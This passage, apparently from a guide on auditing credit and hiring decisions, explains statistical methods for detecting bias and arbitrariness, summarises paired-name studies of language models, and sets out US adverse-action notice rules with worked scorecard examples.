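Morla and colleagues also caught an error in their first draft. They had subtracted the lowest of six group scores from the highest, found a gap about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of the same file, and taken this as evidence of bias. But the gap between the highest and lowest results grows with the number of results, even when they vary only by chance. Two dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by 4.1. For noise that follows a bell curve, the average gap across six results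 is about 2.25 times the gap between two, so nearly all of the apparent bias came from comparing six numbers with two. The remedy is to shuffle the group labels within each set of matching files and see how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

### How many files, and how many runs

The number of runs an auditor needs depends on whether they are testing the treatment of one applicant or the system as a whole. To show that a change lowered one applicant's approval probability from 0.9 to 0.7, an auditor needs about 60 runs of each version. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

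To test the system as a whole, an auditor needs to run each version of a file only once, provided there are enough files. If the change lowers the probability of approval from 0.9 to 0.7, about 65 files give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If it lowers the probability only to 0.85, the auditor needs about 700 files for the same chance.

Running the same files more times can't replace adding files, because a hundred runs of ten files show very accurately how the system treats those ten applicants but reveal little about how it treats anyone else. Bellibatlu and colleagues first measured repeat variation of 13.6% on four patients, then 8.7% on 16. To expect 25 disagreements, an audit would need 184 cases at the first rate and 289 at the second. With only four disagreements, McNemar's test cannot give a convincing result even if all four go the same way, because that would happen by chance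 one time in eight.

When the system gives scores, Morla and colleagues recommend 36 sets of matching files with three runs each. That should detect a shift half as large as the typical variation between runs about 97% of the time. Fifty sets with two runs each detect it about as often with nearly the same total number of runs, but the third run gives a better measure of the variation between runs, which can't be measured with only one run.

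### The pull of close cases

Decisions on files near the approval threshold are the easiest to flip, which makes those files attractive to an auditor with a small budget. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 96 combinations of patient and decision ten times each on their main model. The result was the same in all ten runs for 75 combinations and varied for the other 21.

Suppose 10% of a lender's files are close to the cut-off, and a new surname flips 40% of those but only 1% of the rest. An auditor who tests 500 close files will find about 200 flips, while one who tests 500 random files will find about 25. The first auditor has far more cases to investigate, but would be badly wrong to tell the public that surnames change 40% of the lender's decisions. The true rate is:

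0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 1% = 4.9%

The best design is to sample both kinds of file and weight the results this way. If a system gives no score, the auditor has to find the close files by running each file several times and picking those with mixed results. The auditor should then use new runs to measure the effect. Some files will have looked close only by chance, and reusing the runs that selected them would exaggerate how much their results vary.

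### Bias, chance and the choice of model

An applicant can get an arbitrary decision for three reasons, and fixing one may do nothing about the others.

| What decided the case | How an auditor can tell | What the lender can do |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact | Changing the fact moves approvals or scores beyond repeat variation | Remove the fact and its proxies |
| Chance | The unchanged file gets different answers | Make the system repeatable, take a majority of several runs, or send the file to a person |
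| The choice of model | Equally accurate models disagree about the file | Combine several models, or send disputed files to a person |

Reducing randomness does not remove bias. Suppose the lender runs each file five times and takes the majority decision. The original file's approval probability rises from 90% to 99%, and the changed file's from 70% to 84%, so the gap narrows from 20 points to 15 but does not close. Voting also leaves some of the randomness. On the main model Bellibatlu and colleagues tested, a majority of five runs eliminated only 39% of the repeat variation.

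If the lender instead makes the system always give its most probable decision, the system will approve both files every time, and its decisions will no longer show the bias. But an applicant whose approval probability falls from 55% to 45% because of a surname will be refused every time. An auditor must therefore use the same settings as the lender, because setting the temperature to zero for the audit alone would test a different system.

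### When an equally good model would have disagreed

A lender's choice of model may be arbitrary even if its system gives the same result each time it scores the same application and ignores every irrelevant fact. The example scorecard gives half a point for each month in the current job. Suppose a version that gives a quarter of a point predicts defaults just as well. Under that version, the woman in the first worked example, at an address outside district A, would score 9 instead of 12.5 and be refused. Researchers call this disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity. A replay cannot detect it, because the lender's archive holds the decisions of only one model.

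Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured the problem by retraining models on random samples of the same data. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of the retrained models agree about a person. If B models split into B₁ in favour and B₀ against:

Self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ ÷ [B(B − 1)]

If 100 models split 82 to 18 on a person's case, the self-consistency for that person is about 0.7, and an even split gives about 0.5. The researchers trained 101 models on records from COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. About half the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, meaning the models split almost evenly on them. Yet the models' average error rates differed little between racial groups. An audit of group averages could have passed any of these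 models without revealing how many individual predictions were arbitrary.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found much less disagreement in records of 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia. They compared 78 scoring rules with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups. The rules gave quite different weights to the same facts, yet two picked at random agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Most disputed cases were near the threshold.

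The two results are not directly comparable, because Cooper and colleagues varied the training data while Singh and Castillo searched for different rules that fitted the same data. The Catalan rules also had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising someone's risk score because of progress in rehabilitation, which may have left less room for disagreement. A lender cannot assume that its own models resemble either set, but it can check by retraining them.

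In lending, chance in whether borrowers repay is a further source of arbitrariness. Someone with an 80% chance of repaying a loan either repays it or doesn't, and the model learns from whichever happened. George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, point out that the same borrowers could easily have produced a different training set, and so a different model. Since the loans can't be rerun, the researchers use the model's own probabilities to simulate new repayment outcomes, retrain the model on them many times, and measure how much each person's prediction varies. The method depends on the original probabilities being roughly right, because a model that was wrongly certain about everyone would show almost no variation.

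Cooper and colleagues propose having many models vote and making no decision when the models disagree too much. Someone else then has to decide, and people are inconsistent too. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 22,000 bail decisions in Harris County, Texas. The same judge reached the same result in similar cases 76% of the time, compared with about 55% for different judges. Because the cases were not identical, some of the differences may have been justified.

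Singh and Castillo prefer to give each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the 78 rules. This wrongly labelled 28% of people who did not reoffend as likely reoffenders, compared with 43% for the single models they started from. But it missed 31% of those who did reoffend, up from 17%. They defend the trade-off by arguing that doubt should favour the person facing punishment. This argument is weaker for loans. The equivalent policy would approve anyone whom at least one model approved, and a default would harm the borrower as well as the lender.

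### Barach's hiring audit

The hiring audit that Barach published in August 2026 tests a fixed logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. The same file always gets the same score, so every change in the decision is a systematic effect of the fields that Barach changed, rather than of randomness or the choice of model.

Barach trained one model on Adult, a public set of US census records, and treated an income above $50,000 as equivalent to advancing in a hiring process. The protected attributes were sex, race and being 40 or older. Education, weekly hours and type of employment counted as merit. He trained a second model on the COMPAS records, with race as the only protected attribute. He then rescored everyone using the advantaged group's values for the protected attributes.

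The score shift's figure of 0.963, given earlier, is an area under the curve measured on 14,653 Adult records. It is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped decision ranks above a randomly chosen unflipped one. Ranking people by membership of a disadvantaged group reached 0.672, and ranking them by closeness to the cut-off reached 0.883. Barach also looked for harmed candidates, whom the model rejected but would have advanced with the protected fields changed. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of these candidates, while a review based on group membership found 6%.

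Barach defines a biased decision as one that flips in the replay, so the 0.963 measures only how well the size of a shift predicts whether that same shift crossed the cut-off. On COMPAS the figure was 1.000, which Barach attributes to there being only one protected attribute. These figures do not show that the method finds discrimination.

The review figure is also less useful than it looks, because after two runs an auditor already knows which rejected candidates would have advanced. They account for 0.90% of the decisions, or about 130 people, so a reviewer could read all of their files instead of reading 5% of all files to find just over half of them.

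A better test would need a standard that doesn't come from the replay. For example, someone could secretly build known penalties into a model and see whether the auditor finds them. Morla and colleagues planted a large disparity to test their own method, and the method detected it. Researchers could also have experienced recruiters judge a sample of cases without seeing the replay results, to learn whether flips match what people regard as unfair.

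Of the Adult decisions, 8.0% flipped: 0.90% changed from rejection to advance, and 7.1% from advance to rejection. The second figure is surprising because the test gives everyone the advantaged group's values. For at least one protected attribute, the value that Barach treated as advantaged must have lowered some people's scores. It would therefore be a serious mistake to read the 8.0% flip rate as the share of candidates harmed by bias.

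Barach also tried changing every flipped decision to its replay result. He measured the effect with the disparate impact ratio, the disadvantaged group's rate of advancing divided by the advantaged group's. Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible employment discrimination.

| Dataset and attribute | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.078 | 0.449 |
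| Adult, race | 0.386 | 0.582 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.645 | 0.703 |

All three ratios improved, but none reached 0.80. Barach's explanation is that the merit features are correlated with sex and race. If women in the data work fewer paid hours than men, a model that rewards long hours will still favour men after the auditor has changed every sex field. Also, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women in the Adult data had high incomes, so even a model that predicted everyone's income correctly would have a ratio of only 0.36.

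Much of the improvement on Adult also appears to have come from rejecting more people. The model originally advanced 12.8% of candidates. The correction would take away 7.1% and add 0.9%, leaving about 6.6%, roughly half the original number. On COMPAS, nearly all the flips went in the person's favour, so the correction would have taken a good outcome away from almost nobody.

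## What paired tests of language models have found

Barach's hiring model was a formula with fixed weights. A language model reads the whole file, including names and letters, so an applicant's identity can affect the answer in many more ways. Researchers look for such effects by giving a model the same file under two identities and comparing the results. Most invent the files or adapt real ones, and nearly all write their own prompts. Their experiments therefore test a model under conditions the researchers chose, whereas a replay tests the system that made the decision.

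### From early tests to current models

In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues had a language model write short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, then varied the race and gender of the person described. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) count this study among those that found favouritism towards women and minorities.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) tested mortgage decisions using 1,000 real US applications from 2022. They made six versions of each, combining two stated races with three invented credit scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, and suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher. Seven other models showed similar patterns. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" removed the approval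 gap and cut the interest rate gap by about 60%.

Underwriting software would not normally see the applicant's race. When Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) presented the study again, they also reported results for weaker signals of race. A distinctively Black name lowered approvals by 1.3 points. Naming a city with a large Black population lowered them by 0.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

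Later hiring tests mostly found small gaps in the other direction. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real US job postings. They gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name, and asked whether to offer a phone screen. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

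Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, and suggest that developers' training against bias caused it. The evidence for a reversal is weak, because their study included only one model from 2023, and Tamkin and colleagues found favouritism towards minorities that same year. The GPT-4 Turbo version that disfavoured Black mortgage applicants also dates from early 2024, when the reversal should already have begun.

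The averages also don't show many of the individual flips. The model with the largest gap, Llama 3.1 8B, gave different answers to 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. By the study's figures, roughly 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one. Some of the flips may be due to variation between repeated runs of the same prompt, which the study did not measure.

Morla and colleagues also found small effects in their invented hiring files. White men's names scored lowest in all four results that remained statistically significant after correction, but the effects were at most about a third of the typical variation between runs.

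Vohra and Ravikiran ran the most recent of these tests in September 2026. They put 40 different names on invented files, 12 each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

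This is good evidence that large gaps are absent under these conditions, but 12 files per field can't represent the variety of real applicants. The lending result is also weaker than the hiring one. In hiring but not in lending, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty as large as one that an earlier study had reported for charitable aid.

### Realistic prompts can bring the gaps back

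Most of these tests use short, bare prompts. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) checked whether results from such prompts hold for more realistic ones. They took 111 real résumés from the IT sector, changed the names to suggest different races and genders, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

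With a bare prompt, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added details that an employer's prompt might contain, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps grew to as much as 12 percentage points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Mistral Small's gap in favour of Black candidates, for example, grew from 2 points to 11.

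The details interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. The researchers tested three leading commercial models of the time with Meta's description of itself:

| Prompt | Gap in favour of Black candidates |
|---|---|
| Bare prompt, yes-or-no answer | Close to zero |
| Meta's description added, yes-or-no answer | 6 to 9 points |
| Meta's description added, reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
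| The same, with only the top 10% to be accepted | The gap returns |

Karvonen and Marks found gaps of similar size after deleting every phrase that praised diversity from Meta's text, which suggests that those phrases did not cause the gaps.

Removing names did not solve the problem either. When the researchers added an alumni group to anonymous résumés, the four smaller models they tested favoured candidates from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown or Emory. A college can signal things other than race, such as prestige, but the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race.

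The résumés were real throughout, but the wording around them produced the gaps, so using real files was not enough to make the test realistic. An auditor who pastes archived loan files into a prompt of their own could make the same mistake. A replay audit needs the whole decision record, including the lender's instructions, policy text, output format and approval standard. Invented applicants are still useful for cases that rarely appear in the archive, but the auditor should run them through the lender's actual prompt.

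The test is also valid only for that prompt. If the lender adds a paragraph about its values or tells the model to be more selective, the auditor has to run the comparison again.

The 2025 study's prompts usually lacked detailed job descriptions, and its models are no longer current. Newer models may handle realistic prompts better, but Vohra and Ravikiran deliberately kept their prompts minimal, so their results can't show whether this is true.

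### Equal approvals with race still represented inside

A model can give equal results and still process the applicant's race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann, Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, looked for this in mortgage decisions. They gave Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 1,500 pairs of invented applications. Each pair had the same credit score band, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black one.

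The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, with 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name. With so few differing pairs, a true gap in approval rates of more than about three-quarters of a percentage point is unlikely for this prompt and mix of applicants.

The researchers then examined the model's internal calculations. A language model works in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. Activation steering means changing those numbers while the model is running:

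1. Run both versions of every application and save the numbers from one layer.
2. Subtract the White-name numbers from the Black-name numbers, and average the differences across all pairs.
3. Run an application again, adding a multiple of that average difference to its numbers at that layer.
4. Check whether the decision changes.

In symbols, step 3 is:

New numbers = original numbers + d × α × average difference

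Here d is +1 to push the application towards the Black-name pattern and −1 to push it towards the White-name pattern, and α sets the strength of the push. The average difference grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then dropped to about 8 in the last.

For the steering test, the researchers used 32 applications with White names that the model had approved. Pushing them towards the Black-name pattern in the middle layers, at a strength of 40, turned almost all of the approvals into refusals. Pushing applications with Black names towards the White-name pattern had much less effect, whether the model had originally approved or refused them.

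This asymmetry does not show that language models in general associate Black names with bad credit, because in another model, Qwen2.5, steering worked best in later layers and on applications with Black names. A third model, Llama 3.1, stopped giving coherent answers when steered, so its results provide little evidence for or against a general association.

Steering might change decisions simply because any disturbance confuses the model. As a placebo test, the researchers repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The internal differences were much smaller, and steering with them flipped far fewer approvals, which suggests that the original effect had something to do with race and not just with swapping names. But the researchers multiplied these smaller differences by the same strength, so they also disturbed the model less. A placebo disturbance as large as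 the original would be a better test.

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditing outputs is not enough, but their steering results alone don't establish this. A strength of 40 means adding forty times the average difference between the two sets of names, which is far more than changing a name on an application would normally add.

Their other experiments are closer to what could happen at a lender. They had a second model rewrite the underwriting instructions to disadvantage Black applicants without saying so. In four attempts, it produced instructions that never mentioned race but led to different approval rates. The most extreme case had rates of 37.6% for White names and 10.0% for Black names, and the mildest had 19.6% and 17.8%. The two sets of instructions with the widest gaps told the model to consider the applicant's name, which a careful reviewer should notice. The researchers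 also created a large gap by training only 5,888 parameters added to a 12-billion-parameter model.

In both experiments, the researchers detected the new bias through an output audit, by comparing approval rates. The first audit was right about the original prompt and model, but detecting bias in the altered ones took another audit. Karvonen and Marks had already seen something similar in the same version of Gemma, which treated job candidates about equally with a bare prompt but not with a realistic one. Output audits therefore seem limited to the conditions tested, which is a less damaging criticism than saying they miss bias already affecting decisions.

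The best argument for looking inside the model is that nobody can test every prompt a lender might use later. An internal test could reveal that a model is likely to become biased after a small change. For this to be useful, someone would have to show that models that are easy to steer are also more likely to develop gaps in ordinary use. The method also needs to be reliable. When Tripathy and Buckmann tried another tool, meant to separate a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, they found no concept for race.

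### When irrelevant wording changes the answer

Because the prompt can strongly affect the results, testers need to record exactly what they ran. CAFFE, a testing framework from Parziale and colleagues, records the prompt and any conversation that came before it. It generates prompts based on known stereotypes and measures how similar the paired answers are in meaning. In tests on GPT, Llama and Mistral models, it improved detection of unfair answers by up to 60% compared with an earlier method.

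Similarity of meaning is a risky measure for loan offers, because two offers could have almost identical wording but interest rates of 6% and 9%. An auditor should compare the decisions and terms directly, and use similarity of meaning only for text such as explanatory letters.

Details unrelated to identity can change answers too. In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) took questions that four systems had answered correctly and added background sentences that did not affect the right answer. One neutral sentence moved 2.2% to 8.4% of the answers to a particular wrong option. When the researchers searched for an effective addition, with up to 64 attempts per question, they found one for 61% to 73% of the questions. Human reviewers judged 92% of a sample of the successful additions natural and irrelevant to the correct answer.

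The questions covered general knowledge, reasoning and choosing software tools, so these rates aren't estimates of how often loan decisions would change. The higher figures come from a deliberate search and would greatly overstate the effect of ordinary wording. But even the lower figures are larger than many of the gaps between groups in the hiring studies. An auditor who adds a sentence to signal someone's background should therefore make the sham edit an equally long sentence that gives no such signal.

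The best evidence from real financial text comes from a study of complaints. For *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) took 1,000 complaints from the CFPB's public database and had language models rewrite each one in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, education levels, social classes and places. Three systems then decided whether the complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

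Complaints written in older, more educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but every gap in the rate of monetary remedies was below half a percentage point. Individual outcomes were less stable. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 6.3% with GPT-5 mini. With GPT-5 mini, 23% of complaints would have received money when written in some styles but not in others.

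Some of the rewrites may have changed the facts. Two other models checked a sample, and one flagged a material change in 3.3% of rewrites while the other flagged 11.7%. But for GPT-4o mini, disagreements were almost as common when only the rewrites that passed the check were counted. The systems also responded at least 49 times more strongly to relevant facts, such as a documented bank error, than to style, so they weren't answering at random.

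Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o mini's education and class gaps by about 90%, but it reversed two of the gaps in another system and did not make individual decisions noticeably more consistent. A lender that standardised applicants' letters would have to check both the gaps between groups and the consistency of individual decisions.

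*FINTRUST*, by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), shows how easily chance can be mistaken for bias. They changed age, race and sex in public German credit records and asked 11 models whether the customer would default. They report that predictions changed more often in models that reason before answering, although two such models, Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1, were among the best in this test. But they set the temperature to 0.8 where they could, so some predictions would probably have changed without any edit.

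### Why the studies disagree about direction

| Study | Files | Signal of identity | Answer required | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | Real mortgage applications with invented credit scores | Stated race | Approval and interest rate | White applicants |
| Karvonen and Marks | Real résumés with altered details | Name or college | Interview or not | Black and female candidates, with realistic prompts |
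| Gao and colleagues | Invented candidates for real jobs | Name | Phone screen or not | Black and female candidates, with most later models |
| Morla and colleagues | Invented files | Name | Decision and score | Everyone but White men, slightly, in some hiring tests |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Invented mortgage applications | Name | Approval or refusal | Neither group |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Invented files | Name | Rating, decision or ranking | No group, after correction |

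These studies differ in several ways, so comparing their headline results can't show which difference matters. The model clearly matters, since Gao and colleagues gave every model the same files and instructions and still found gaps in both directions. The prompt also matters, since Karvonen and Marks got different results when they changed it and kept the same résumés.

Results also depend on how a test signals group membership. In the mortgage study, stating the applicant's race affected approvals more than six times as much as implying it with a name, and interest rates about 3.5 times as much. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that different signals for the same group could change both the size and the direction of the apparent bias. Even two lists of Black names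 may differ in the social class they suggest.

The evidence on output format is mixed. In a 2026 study of charitable aid by Lukk, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and triage and did not find it. They found that models gave the first applicant on a list a small advantage, about as large as any effect of the names.

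Ranking nearly identical files is even less informative, because the models tied them every time, whether the files differed in the name or only in a minor detail such as a hobby. When the models were asked what such a request was for, the answer was usually a fairness or bias test. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore had to mix applicants of different quality to learn anything from the rankings.

The approval threshold also affects the size of a gap, because a small penalty only changes decisions on applicants near the cut-off. In an extreme case, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the top-10% instruction, so Karvonen and Marks had to use an older model. A threshold can also reverse the gap if a name helps weak applicants and hurts strong ones.

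Sometimes the disagreement is just a mistake in the comparison. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their prompts, applications with Black names at first seemed to score 0.32 points lower than those with White names. But the two groups had different applications, and when the researchers compared comparable ones, the difference fell to 0.01.

### What remains unknown about lenders' live systems

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a paired test of a language model inside a lender's live system, with the lender's own instructions, documents, cut-offs and staff. The existing studies can't show how often a real lender's decisions would flip, which group would do worse, or whether staff correct the model's errors or add to them.

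Lenders may also use language models differently from the way these experiments did. Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to let an off-the-shelf model underwrite mortgages directly. Tripathy and Buckmann note that conventional models usually predict default better from tables of financial data, and that lenders are more likely to use language models to extract information from documents and pass it on. An audit that compared only final approvals could miss unequal treatment during that extraction.

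*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents for mortgage applications, asked models which bank deposits could be of foreign origin and varied the names attached to them. Non-English personal names led the models to classify deposits as foreign in 74% of cases. The question encouraged the models to guess from the names, so the rate might be lower in normal use. But if a lender's software made the same guess, applicants could face extra questions about where their money came from, even if they all got their loans.

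## Checking the reasons given to refused applicants

When a US lender refuses an applicant, an auditor can check the reasons in the adverse action notice as well as the outcome. Suppose the lender tells the woman in district A that it refused her because of her debts. A replay can show whether lower debts would have got her the loan, and whether changing a fact the lender didn't mention would also have got it for her.

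### What US lenders must tell people

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, requires a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender must put a refusal in writing, along with either the specific reasons or a statement that the applicant can ask for them. If the applicant asks within 60 days, the lender must provide the reasons within 30 days of the request. If the lender makes a different offer, such as a smaller loan, and the applicant doesn't take it, the lender has 90 days from the offer to send the notice.

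The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant didn't reach the qualifying score. "You scored 4.5 points and needed 10" would break the rule, even though it is true and precise.

The bureau's official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, covers accuracy:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
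- The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if applicants wouldn't see what it has to do with repayment. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example.
- If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.
- If the lender uses a score followed by human judgement, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. When a borderline score goes to a loan officer who then refuses, they must come from both stages.

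The commentary is less strict about detail. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The lender does not have to give a fixed number of reasons, though the bureau thinks more than four are unlikely to help. If the woman's address was a principal reason for her refusal, the lender has to tell her so, even if it looks bad.

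The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a further notice when a lender bases a refusal wholly or partly on a credit report, as the Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011) explains. The lender must disclose any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. It must also name the agency that supplied the report and tell applicants that they have the right to get a free copy and dispute errors.

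These key factors explain the credit score, not the loan decision, so disclosing them doesn't satisfy the ECOA requirement. They are also harder to check, because the lender's record contains the woman's score of 655 but not the formula behind it. An auditor can replay her application with a score of 700, but can't find out whether a late payment lowered her score by those 45 points.

### The withdrawn guidance on complex algorithms

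The CFPB applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it told lenders not to use complex algorithms if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not rely on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample notices if none of its items accurately described the real reason.

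The second circular gave the example of a model that refuses someone because of their profession. Telling that person their income was insufficient would probably break the rule, even if the lender saw the profession as a sign of future income. An auditor could check such a notice with two replays, one that raises only the income and one that changes only the profession. If only the second changes the decision, the lender gave the wrong reason.

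Neither circular is in effect as of December 2026. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, both were among 67 documents that the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains how consumers' lawyers can still use them in court.

Regulation B and its commentary, which the withdrawn circulars interpreted, still require accurate reasons and make no exception for complicated models. The bureau's April 2026 rule on disparate impact doesn't appear to have changed this, since none of the changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns notices. A lender that can't explain its model is therefore still at risk, but anyone who challenges it now has to argue from Regulation B itself.

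A trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), reports that the bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" on 5 May 2026 with much the same message as the first circular. No official copy appears to exist, and the column's description fits Circular 2022-03 so closely that the number and date may well be mistakes.

### Picking reasons from a score

An applicant may lose points on every factor, so the lender needs a way to pick out the principal reasons. The commentary describes two methods and allows any other that gives substantially similar results. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for that factor. One method uses the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the cut-off, and the other uses the average among all applicants.

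Suppose the lender instead compares the woman in district A with its average approved applicant, who has a credit score of 700, a debt-to-income ratio of 33%, 20 months in the job and an address outside the district. The last two columns show the results when an auditor replaces one of her facts at a time with the average applicant's.

| Factor | Her points | Average approved applicant | Shortfall | Her total after replacing this factor | Decision |
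|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 27.5 | 50 | 22.5 | 27 | Approved |
| Debt-to-income | −22 | −6 | 16 | 20.5 | Approved |
| Address | −8 | 0 | 8 | 12.5 | Approved |
| Months in job | 7 | 10 | 3 | 7.5 | Refused |

The lender would list her credit score first and her address third if it ranked the reasons by shortfall. Comparing her with a different average can change the order. Suppose the applicants who only just qualified had an average credit score of 650, a debt-to-income ratio of 39% and 10 months in the job, and a quarter of them lived in district A. Their average points would be 25, −18, 5 and −2, which add up to 10. Compared with them, the woman is ahead on credit score and time in the job, 4 points behind on debt and 6 points behind on address. Her address is now the main reason, and her credit score is no longer a reason.

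Both lists accurately describe how the scorecard works. But a lender uneasy about its district penalty could use the first comparison and give only the top two reasons, leaving out her address. If a comparison with the average for all applicants ranked the reasons in the same order, the lender could argue that it had followed the commentary.

### Decisive and contributory reasons

A reason is contributory if it lowered the applicant's score compared with whoever the lender chose as the standard, and decisive if replacing that factor alone would have changed the decision. Compared with the average approved applicant, all four of the woman's factors are contributory, but her time in the job isn't decisive. Even the maximum credit, given for 24 months, would bring her to only 9.5 points, so no length of employment would have got her the loan.

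Regulation B doesn't require the reasons to be decisive. A lender that listed the applicant's time in her job would be describing the scoring accurately, but she could easily conclude that staying a little longer would have been enough to get approved.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) compare two ways of explaining a decision in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. Principal reasons are the factors that weighed most heavily against the applicant, while a counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Both have the weakness that someone has to choose a few factors and leave out the rest.

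To make that choice, the lender has to compare unlike things, such as 45 points of credit score and 8 percentage points of debt. The example scorecard converts everything to points, but a machine-learning model may have no common unit. A lender could scale each factor by its spread in the data, but the spread is a poor guide to how hard the factor is for an applicant to change. Barocas and colleagues warn that this discretion gives decision-makers a great deal of power over what people find out.

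An auditor can limit that power by testing the whole notice:

1. Match each stated reason to the fields it describes in the decision record.
2. Choose the replacement values before running anything.
3. Replace each stated factor alone, and note the score shift and any flip.
4. Replace all the stated factors together.
5. Restore them, then replace all the factors that the lender didn't state.

Step 3 identifies a stated reason that played no part in the refusal. If the lender cited the woman's length of residence, which the scorecard doesn't use, her score would stay at 4.5 whatever value the auditor tried. If she were still refused after step 4, the stated reasons could not be the whole explanation.

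In step 5, the auditor looks for omitted reasons. Suppose the notice lists only her credit score and her debts. If the auditor replaces her address and time in the job but leaves the two stated factors unchanged, she scores 15.5 points and is approved. Replacing the address alone also gets her approved, so the auditor can ask the lender why the notice didn't mention it. This result doesn't prove that the notice was unlawful, because the commentary doesn't define a test for whether a factor was decisive. But the lender needs a good explanation for omitting a factor that would have changed the decision on its own, particularly when that factor could be a proxy for race.

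The result depends on the replacement values. If the auditor took them from applicants who only just qualified, the woman's debt ratio would be replaced with 39%, and she would score 8.5 points and still be refused. An audit report that calls a reason "decisive" should therefore state the replacement value used.

### When either of two grounds would be enough

Changing one fact at a time fails when an applicant has two separate problems, either of which is enough for a refusal. Suppose the lender adds two rules to the scorecard and automatically refuses anyone who missed a payment to it in the past year or has spent less than three months in their current job. A man outside district A has a credit score of 690 and a debt-to-income ratio of 35%. He scores 36 points, far more than he needs, but he has been in his job for two months and missed a payment to the lender last spring.

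| Missed payment | Months in job | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | Refused |
| No | 2 | Refused |
| Yes | 20 | Refused |
| No | 20 | Approved |

Both the missed payment and the length of his employment mattered, but an auditor who changed only one of them would still see a refusal. Only the joint change in the last row shows that the two rules together explain the refusal.

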